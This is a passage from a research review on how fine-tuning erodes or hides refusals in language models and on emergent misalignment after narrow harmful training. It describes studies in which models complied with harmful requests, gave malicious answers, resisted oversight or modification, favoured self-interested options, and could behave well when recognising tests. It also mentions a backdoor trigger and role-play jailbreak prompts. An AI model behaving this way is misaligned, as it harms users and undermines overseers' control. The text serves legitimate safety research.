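$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{r\,(r\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}})}{(s^2+r^2)^{3/2}}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the hidden state and *r* is the size of the part that is specific to each new fact. The two γ terms measure how much the shared and the individual parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions.

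At first the individual parts point to wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Because normalization fixes the length of each hidden state, a larger shift makes the individual part smaller, which helps while that part is wrong. Once the model has learned the new facts, γ_individual becomes positive. The shift now suppresses useful information, so gradient descent reduces the shift. By then γ_shared is close to zero, since the shared direction can favour one half of the answers but cannot pick out the right answer within that half. Without normalization the equation is ds/dt = α γ_shared, so nothing reverses the shift and the old facts stay hidden.

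Even with normalization, recovery is incomplete. The specific parts of the keys overlap slightly by chance, so each new fact also moves each old hidden state differently, and these small movements add up. Palit and colleagues separated the two effects by removing the part of the weight change that acts on μ. When recall was lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, so by then a small part of the loss was erosion.

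Even erosion, which looks most like pure forgetting, comes from learning in this model, because the model applies what it learned from new facts to old ones. When it got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

The larger model was OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts it already knew. They fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers instead, recall kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Their explanation is that the type of product partly predicts the manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and gradient descent never removes the shift.

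In both cases, subtracting the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. So even when recall declines steadily and doesn't recover, most of the forgotten facts can still be hidden in the model. These results come from only one model, though, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

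### Whether refusals behave like facts

In the toy model, a common shift would lower *b*, and erosion would gradually shrink *w*. This account would apply to refusals only if several conditions held.

Harmful requests would need to share much of their internal representation with the requests in the new data. This seems likely, since both reach the model as user messages in the same format, and Lu and colleagues found that refusals can spread even to a question about hurricanes. The new answers would also need to differ from refusals in some consistent way, as they do in most fine-tuning data, where nearly every request gets an answer.

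The new examples must also produce a large error in a common direction, which is a harder condition to meet. The new facts did this because the model began by giving confident wrong answers. Harmful examples do it too, because a chat model begins by refusing them. The model already complies with ordinary examples, so any large common error would have to come from something else the new answers share, such as their style. The theory would then cover ordinary data only if learning that style also pushed the model away from refusing.

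Guo and colleagues found some evidence of a shift like this. They took a Llama model with extra safety training, fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary examples, and estimated from each layer how strongly the model favoured words that open a refusal or a compliant answer. On harmful requests, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. We would expect this if fine-tuning had hidden the refusals. A hidden refusal should also leave a stronger refusal signal on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but they measured the signals only on harmful requests.

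They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. This result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them should restore most of the preference wherever in the network the change began.

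Refusals did not come back by themselves in these experiments. The standard Llama model still complied with 71.2% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 ordinary examples, only slightly less than after 100. For the version with extra safety training, the rate was 59.6% after 100 examples and 67.6% after 5,000. This is consistent with the theory, because if every request in the data gets an answer, a shift towards answering may never become a hindrance, much as the shared direction stayed useful for the real products. But the longer training also severely damaged general knowledge, so some erosion probably occurred as well.

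### Definitions that still work

If forgetting and learning come from the same update, we can ask what kind of change the update made and what about the new data caused it, but it makes little sense to ask whether the model forgot or learned.

Refusals are hidden if undoing one change that harmful requests share restores the refusals while the model still answers harmless requests. They are eroded if different requests need different corrections. The test must include harmless requests because the crude repair in the toy model restored refusals of harmful requests in all three cases, so those refusals alone do not distinguish the cases.

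If the original weights are available, one way to test this is to subtract the strongest direction of the weight change, as Palit and colleagues did. A random direction of the same size should serve as a control. The more common test is brief retraining, which Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* to show that old knowledge had survived. Subtraction has an advantage over this test because retraining can teach a behaviour as well as uncover it.

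Fine-tuning that hides refusals without erasing them may still have taught the model to comply. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradients from refusal examples lie mostly in a few directions, and that the main ones are nearly opposite to the gradients from harmful examples. A Llama 3 model had harmful compliance rates of 95.5% after fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data, 84.5% after identity-shifting data and 18.5% after an ordinary dataset of database queries. Training on a single, carefully selected refusal reduced the rate to zero in all three cases. If one small correction works in all these cases, we cannot use easy repair to determine whether the model had learned to comply.

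To separate lost refusals from learned compliance, we need to know whether the damage depends on the content of the new data. If the new examples no longer taught the model to comply but changed the weights by the same amount, the damage that disappeared would be learned compliance, and the damage that remained would be loss of refusals. In the matched comparison by He and colleagues, harmful examples did far more damage than random ordinary ones, which suggests that most of the damage from harmful data is learned. The test is imperfect because the model starts with larger errors on harmful examples, which probably change the weights more even with identical settings. Adding random noise to the original model's weights, equal in size to the harmful update, would help show how much of the damage comes from the size of the change alone.

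A model fine-tuned on ordinary data can learn the data's style and format as well as the habit of answering. One way to separate these effects is to train the model on its own answers, as Fraser and colleagues did, because this keeps its style and format while every request still gets an answer. If the model still refuses harmful requests afterward, the habit of answering was not enough to cause the original loss of refusals.

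## Behavioural tests for eager compliance

Repeating the fine-tuning requires the original weights and the training data, but someone who can only query the model can still test how broadly its behaviour changed. Losing refusals should mostly affect how the model responds to harmful requests, whereas a general eagerness to comply should affect its other responses too.

The results are hard to interpret without controls. The original chat model should answer the same questions under the same settings, since even an untouched model sometimes complies. Another useful control is a copy of the original model that has been fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind and amount. If the suspect model changes more than this copy does, the extra change comes from the content of its data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

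| Test | If the model only lost refusals | If the model learned to comply | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | More compliance, perhaps patchy | More compliance, perhaps more uniform | Original chat model |
| Borderline and harmless requests | Fewer needless refusals | Fewer needless refusals; an obedient model also attempts tasks it should query | Both |
| Requests with and without cues from the training data | Similar compliance either way | More compliance with the cues | Original model, given the same cues |
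| Answers that begin with a refusal | The model finishes refusing | The model goes on to give harmful content | Original model, given the same opening |
| Questions on other matters | Little change | Change if it learned obedience or a harmful character; little if it learned only to answer harmful requests | Copy tuned on harmless data |

Harmful requests come first because they establish whether there is anything to explain. They are also where scoring goes wrong most easily.

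### Harmful requests and their scoring

An answer without a refusal may be useless to someone who wants to cause harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on several tasks, including school science questions that take a single letter as the answer. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, classified many of these letters as unsafe. One Qwen model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training, and much of the rise probably came from meaningless answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability and can be a sign of incoherence.

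Searching for stock refusal phrases has the opposite problem, because it can count a response as a refusal when the model gives a warning and then complies. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) compared phrase matching with a language-model judge on 3,000 responses. The two methods agreed on 92.4% of them, and most of the disagreements came from this error.

Using a judge is better, but the results depend on which judge is used. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that small open judges often missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with some help. Some models also labelled nearly all of their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, including answers that a stronger judge did not. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), three judges marked about 23%, 16% and 11% of the same responses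 unsafe. Their rankings of the models by safety differed less than these rates did.

Judges agree much more about refusals than about harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges score 21 open models. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Someone who used one judge for the original model and the other for the fine-tuned model could therefore measure a tenfold increase in harmful compliance even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

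Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge scores the model before and after training. This is true as long as the biases stay the same, but fine-tuning can change the form of the answers, and a judge that handles ordinary prose well may fail on single letters or answers with long disclaimers.

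Tian and colleagues use a sensible scoring scheme. Their judge counts unusable answers, such as empty or unrelated ones, as failures to comply and scores the rest from 1 to 5. If an answer opens with a refusal and then provides harmful content, the score depends on the content. But their compliance rate includes every answer that scores 3 or more, and a 3 means engagement without clearly severe harm. Qi and colleagues count only 5s, so the two teams' rates are not comparable. Reporting refusals, unusable answers, harmless answers and harmful answers separately would be more informative.

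The choice of requests can reverse the result. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, it was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

But even perfect scoring would not show why a model complies. A chat model that has lost its refusals is still a trained assistant, so it may answer straightforward harmful requests as fully as a model that has learned to obey them. Detailed, willing answers are therefore weak evidence of eagerness.

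### Borderline and harmless requests

As the toy model showed, a fall in over-refusal does little to distinguish lost refusals from learned harmful compliance. An unchanged or higher rate of over-refusal would be more surprising.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 95% of harmful coding requests on average, but they also fully refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 4.3% before training. The increase is hard to reconcile with a simple loss of refusals, and general obedience doesn't predict it either. Perhaps the training taught the models to comply with openly harmful instructions and made them erratic on anything less clear, but I would want another team to reproduce the result before building on it.

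Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their 21 models, so neither rate can substitute for the other. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. However, this comparison is between models, and the two rates could still change together when someone fine-tunes a single model.

Harmless requests can also test for general obedience. *CapTrack* (2026), a set of tests for what models lose in later training, measures how often a model attempts a task that lacks necessary information. An obedient model should attempt more of these tasks, while a model that has lost only its refusals of harmful requests should not. The copy tuned on harmless data is an important control because training on examples where every question gets an answer could teach a model to guess.

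### Cues from the training data

Qi and colleagues' identity-shifted models may have depended on cues from their training. Even the template, the fixed wording that surrounds each request, can be a cue.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school maths problems in the template that Qi and colleagues had used. They then gave it 400 harmful requests in different templates:

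| Template at test time | Original model | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 4.8% | 46.4% |
| Plain chat template | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Template with a safety instruction | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The training template alone did not produce much compliance in the original model. The maths results depended on the template too. The trained model solved 33.1% of test problems in the training template but only 15.6% in the plain one, so much of what it had learned seems tied to the template.

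The pattern does not always hold. When Lyu and colleagues trained the model in the plain template, it complied with 11.0% of harmful requests in that template and 20.5% in the other. Some templates apparently make any fine-tuned model less safe, so it is best to test copies trained in different templates.

If a model's compliance depends strongly on cues, the model has not completely lost its refusals. This is weaker evidence that it learned to comply, because a change in the weights could also disturb refusals mainly on inputs that resemble the training data. At most, the model learned from the maths problems to answer any prompt in that template.

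Cues in a prompt can also reveal a harmful character that ordinary questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On eight standard questions unrelated to code, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer like code, the rate reached 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

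### Answers that begin with a refusal

Another test is to see how the model continues an answer that begins with a refusal. If the tester can supply the first words of the answer, they can make every answer begin this way. Otherwise, they have to rely on answers in which the model starts refusing by itself.

A model that has only become less likely to start refusing should usually finish a refusal once it has begun, because the opening words make the rest more probable. If it provides harmful content instead, something is making it more likely to answer. Leong and colleagues also examined how their two Llama-2 models completed refusals.

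Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful cybersecurity data and tested it on 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal, and counted the answers that began with a refusal but then gave harmful content.

| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Refused, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
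| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Even among the 32 requests with an initial refusal probability above 0.9, 22 answers went on to include harmful content. Scoring only the first sentence would have counted all 83 of these answers as refusals.

Forgetting how to start a refusal cannot explain this, since the model had at least a 0.3 probability of starting with a refusal on every request. Learned compliance fits better and is an expected result of training on harmful answers. But safety training may also teach a model to continue a refusal once it has started, and if fine-tuning weakened that habit, the model might comply because of its ordinary helpfulness. The same count for the original model would show how much of the behaviour came from the fine-tuning.

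Training the same model on general harmful requests had a different effect, lowering its average probability of opening with a refusal from 0.86 to 0.05. Tian and colleagues measured this on different test requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two models can comply at similar rates while failing at different points in the answer.

### Questions on other matters

Questions unrelated to harmful requests may be the most informative. Researchers have used them to compare models trained on insecure code with models trained to accept harmful requests. Kaplan used them together with both controls described above.

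Kaplan fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on the same 6,000 medical questions, one with correct answers and the other with subtly harmful ones. The tests included 35 harmful requests and two sets of 180 questions, each with 30 scenarios in six wordings. One set tested whether the model would decline resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed, and the other tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each model answered every request and question twice, with reasoning switched on.

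| Aligned answers | Answers sought per model | Original | Correct advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 70 | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
| Declined self-interested options | 360 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Accepted oversight | 360 | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |

The copy trained on harmful advice complied with 38% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for the original. It was also the only one to become less aligned on self-interest, by 12 percentage points compared with the copy trained on correct advice (95% interval 8 to 17). On oversight, the two copies differed by less than 3 points, which Kaplan treats as only suggestive.

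The fall in refusals from 87% to 79% after correct advice is within the noise, because a test with 35 requests can reliably detect only changes of at least about 11 to 23 points. With reasoning switched off, the correct-advice copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original's, but the copy did not become less aligned on self-interest. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern after the same training, with a 19-point drop in its refusal rate. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the Llama result is close to the limit of what the test can detect, but they suggest that harmless training can weaken refusals without making a model more self-interested, and that harmful advice has an additional effect.

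The experiment shows that the harmful content caused the shift in self-interest, but the content could have done so by teaching the model something new, such as a different character, or by undoing what earlier training had taught it. Kaplan favours the view that such misalignment comes from the erosion of existing alignment. Giving a helpful-only model like OpenAI's the same training and questions would help to tell these explanations apart.

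An average over many traits can hide a change like this. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main experiment, which was sensible because a trait chosen for its large change will often show a smaller one when retested.

Comparing very low rates requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that reliably telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained on insecure code by training it on 10,000 harmless examples. The repaired model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, but the test used only eight questions, so this is weak evidence that the repair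 was incomplete.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

Kaplan also trained copies of Qwen on mixtures of correct and harmful advice. A copy trained on 75% harmful advice scored within 3 points of the correct-advice copy on self-interest with reasoning on, but 30 points lower with reasoning off. For the copy trained entirely on harmful advice, turning reasoning off widened the gap from 12 points to 43 and raised the share of harmful answers to new medical questions from 7% to 54%.

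A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run with the 75% copy, the gap on self-interest was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. The model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions, since under 2% of replies contained misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so answering directly may act as a cue from the training data. Anyone testing a reasoning model should therefore run every test with reasoning both on and off.

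A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Two judges gave Kaplan's questions a rating of about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. But across the 30 self-interest scenarios, the more test-like ones showed no more or less change than the others. This makes an accidental effect less likely, but a model that deliberately behaved well whenever it recognised a test could still pass all of them.

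## Narrow harmful training and wider changes in character

Kaplan's copy trained on harmful medical advice also answered questions unrelated to medicine differently. Larger experiments of this kind are the best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a disposition, because some models in them still refuse nearly everything they refused before but give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

### The insecure-code experiment

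Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw the user had not asked for. They then asked the model free-form questions, such as what it would wish for or what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

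On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. The rate depended on the questions, and was only about 6% on a broader set chosen before testing.

Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired similar requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching version is the more informative control because that model learned to write the same flawed code. The broad misalignment seems to come from what the answer implies about whoever is giving it, which is that they slip flaws into an unsuspecting user's program.

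Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. They tested both models on the eight questions and on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests.

| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers to the eight questions | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | about 20% | about 4% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | under 1% | about 65% |

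The model that accepted 65% of harmful requests gave hardly any malicious answers, though it should have given the most if missing refusals caused them. Someone who tested the insecure-code model only with harmful requests would have found a small decline in safety and missed the larger change, which was its malicious answers.

The comparison shows that refusals and character can fail separately. It doesn't alone show that the insecure-code model learned a new character, because the model could have kept its refusals but lost whatever made it behave like a well-meaning assistant. Another of the team's experiments makes a simple loss less likely. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so it still had the assistant's ordinary character without it.

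### How well the result has held up

Researchers have replicated the basic effect many times, but its size varies widely. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on the original secure and insecure code and gave them the same eight questions. Before training, all four scored between 88 and 94 for alignment and above 96 for coherence.

| Model | Alignment, secure code | Alignment, insecure code | Coherence, secure code | Coherence, insecure code |
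|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.1 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case, since training on insecure code lowered its alignment score by 25 points and barely affected its coherence. The Qwen results are much harder to interpret. Training on secure code alone made Qwen3 ramble, and the judge could score only 140 of the 240 answers from the Qwen3.5 trained on insecure code. Some of the apparent misalignment in the Qwen models may just be damage from fine-tuning.

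Smaller open models often don't show the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found misalignment consistently across training runs in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. The format of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the code versions produced on average about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

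Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out every item on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code could not score as misaligned for writing malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

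Their scoring helps distinguish lost refusals from a changed character. It counts a refusal as good behaviour for dangerous content, abuse, hostility to humans and help with weapons of mass destruction, so a model that merely stopped refusing would score worse on these. It excludes refusals when scoring deception, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination. A rise in these last four behaviours is therefore better evidence of a wider change, provided the model has not become less capable.

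### A character already in the model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed that narrow harmful training strengthens a malicious character that the model already learned to imitate during pretraining, from text about villains, trolls and cynics. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens one of these characters because it makes the insecure answers more probable, and the character's other habits become more probable too.

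Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each with its own direction. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after harmful training. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

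The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it activates mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Both results are evidence that the feature contributes to misaligned behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

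The OpenAI team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each of its own answers and never sees bad examples from anyone else. A score carries very little information, so the training probably selected a malicious character the model already knew how to play rather than creating a new one. Some of the trained reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

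Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used a simpler method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated process takes a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and prompts the model to show the trait and then to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Injecting the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and injecting the other two made them sycophantic or prone to making things up. Fine-tuning on some flawed datasets, including one of wrong answers to maths problems, made the models more evil and more sycophantic. Subtracting the vectors after fine-tuning reversed these changes but also made the models less capable.

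These experiments show that the directions control the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of what fine-tuning changed. The OpenAI team ranked features by how much their activity had increased, so their search would have missed an assistant feature that had weakened. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for both increases and decreases in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and role-play that evades safeguards, and it weakened features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Steering single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Harmful training therefore seems to add harmful tendencies and weaken safe ones at the same time.

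Describing the wider change as "a character" may also be too simple. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models and compared them. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. If both models had adopted the same evil persona, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

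Costa and Vicente suspect that the model also becomes worse at keeping characters distinct. They asked each model to answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models trained on insecure code were also less consistent when they answered the same question again in the same role. Their general knowledge scores did not fall detectably, so they had not broadly lost ability. But training on secure code caused much of the same instability, so damage from ordinary fine-tuning is part of the explanation.

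### How much retraining reversed

The OpenAI team retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on good answers. After 35 steps on secure code, roughly 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. Health advice could therefore repair damage done by code, which fits the idea of a general character that training can strengthen or weaken.

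The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but not to have undone the habit of writing insecure code.

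Fast repair can also result from a quirk in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found almost immediate realignment, but most of it came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A model may have learned to associate answer length with good or bad behavior, so researchers should match the lengths before measuring how fast it recovers.

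### Losing the assistant instead

The main rival explanation is that training on insecure code teaches the model nothing malicious and only removes its assistant character, leaving it closer to the base model. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a forum post, argues this from a replication with GPT-4o. The retrained model played a convincing drunk, spoke of its own religious faith and sometimes gave no answer. On a handful of prompts, with 100 responses from each model, an unmodified GPT-4o judged the retrained model's answers far more likely to have been written by a human.

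Sounding human is a loose measure of how close a model is to a base model, and the post compared the insecure model only with the original GPT-4o. One of the original paper's authors replied that the important comparison is with the models trained on secure code and on insecure code meant for teaching. All three models lose some coherence, so all may have drifted towards the base model, but only the insecure one became malicious.

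*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) offers more direct evidence for a loss. The base and insecure-code versions of an open Qwen coding model gave a malicious answer similarly high probabilities, while the ordinary chat version gave it a much lower one. But this comparison also lacks the secure-code control, so any fine-tuning on code might have had a similar effect.

A purely passive explanation does not easily account for another of Giordani's results. Giordani calculated the direction in which training on the insecure code would move the chat model's weights, with and without the stated teaching purpose. The gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the answers were identical. Some of the opposition may come from the method. Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients, and if that average was taken over both datasets, subtracting it would make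 any two distinct groups look opposed. Even so, changing the stated purpose clearly changed what the model would learn from the same code.

Comparing three fine-tuned models with the same base model would therefore separate the explanations. The three would be trained with the same settings on insecure code, secure code and insecure code for teaching. If the insecure model has moved further towards the base model than the other two, and the base model gives malicious answers about as often as the insecure model does, a loss could explain the insecure model's behaviour. If all three have moved equally far and only one gives malicious answers, the difference came from the content of the training data. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* could help to measure the movement, since it describes a direction in several open models that tracks how much they behave like a helpful assistant.

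OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o became broadly misaligned although it had no refusals to lose. Lost refusals therefore can't explain the change, but the model had been trained as an assistant and could still have lost that character. When OpenAI trained it on harmless human-written data, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times its original 7%, but the bad answers stayed in the few areas where the model had already been giving them. Training on bad advice had a different kind of effect, producing malice across many subjects in nearly the same pattern as in ordinary GPT-4o.

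### Whether any odd data will do

If the assistant character is fragile, training on anything an assistant would not normally write might break it. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this half in jest by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 correct and harmless answers with a toilet theme, and a control on normal answers to the same questions. In 200 answers to each of the eight test questions, the model trained on toilet-themed answers occasionally produced something harmful, such as a suggestion to mix household cleaning products. The control did so less often.

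Owain Evans, an author of the original paper, pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce misalignment rates of 1–2% on such tests, which matters here because the effect was small. Bostock also noticed that the odd answers started with about twice the loss of the normal ones, so the odd data probably changed the model more. This is again the passive explanation, in which a bigger disturbance does more damage.

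A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, is evidence against this. It replaced the toilet humour with mystical language about everything being one awareness. These answers were even less familiar to the model, with a slightly higher starting loss, but they caused less misalignment. Its author concludes that odd data is not enough on its own to cause the effect. Another comment on Bostock's post cites a finding by Anders Woodruff that training a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences caused the effect, but training on popular ones did not. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that training on swearing produces its own pattern of changes. The content of the data seems to influence how a model changes, as well as how much.

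A commenter on Bostock's post suggested a way to think about this. Treat the model as a mixture of characters, each with a weight, and treat fine-tuning as evidence about which character is speaking. The odds of a malicious character against the assistant would then change by

$$\frac{w'_{\text{malicious}}}{w'_{\text{assistant}}}=\frac{w_{\text{malicious}}}{w_{\text{assistant}}}\prod_i\frac{p(a_i\mid x_i,\text{malicious})}{p(a_i\mid x_i,\text{assistant})}$$

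where *w* is a character's weight before training, *w′* is its weight afterwards, and each example consists of a request *x* and an answer *a*. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the malicious character and each insecure answer is twice as likely to come from it. Ten examples would multiply the odds by 1,024 and make the two about equally likely. If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so each ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. Real fine-tuning is much less tidy, since thousands of examples left GPT-4o giving acceptable answers most of the time.

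The weights must add up to one, so on this view a model can't gain a malicious character without losing some of the assistant. This fits what Vetter and colleagues found, and suggests it is better to ask what replaced the assistant. The change was a loss if a base model's ordinary mixture of voices took over, but the model learned something from the data if one unpleasant voice gained far more weight than the others.

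A small piece of evidence supports the latter. The same commenter gave the base model DeepSeek-V3.1-Base some of the test questions, formatted as a chat with an assistant. Of about 30 answers, nearly all were what an ordinary assistant might write, and one was openly murderous. The test was far too small and informal to give a rate. But recent base models have been trained on many conversations with assistants, so reverting to base-model behavior may not make a model malicious at all.

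### Obedient characters

Identity-shifting fine-tuning also teaches a character, and does so explicitly, but the character is obedient and has no ill will. In the mixture picture, training raises the weight of an agent who does whatever the user asks. That agent would help with fraud on request but would have no reason to recommend it to someone who asked how to earn money.

Betley and colleagues' model trained to accept harmful requests behaved roughly this way, accepting many requests but giving hardly any malicious answers. The comparison is indirect, because that model learned compliance from harmful requests rather than from a stated identity. Qi and colleagues measured how often their identity-shifted models complied with harmful requests, which can't show whether the models also became malicious elsewhere. There is some reason to check, because OpenAI's toxic persona feature responds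 to prompts that assign the model an unrestricted role, and an obedient role might carry some of the same associations.

An obedient model could pass all eight questions and still agree with a user's false beliefs or carry out a foolish instruction, so the questions alone would be a poor test of it. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues might detect such a change, because sycophancy is one of the eight behaviours it measures. Treating this obedience as the same condition as a malicious character would be misleading, though, because an obedient model and a malicious one would endanger different users.

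### How the training objective affects drift

Harmless data can also shift a model's character, and the size of the shift seems to depend on the training objective, the quantity that training optimises. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks in *Objective Matters*, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and school maths. They measured character with questions about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer that fitted the trait.

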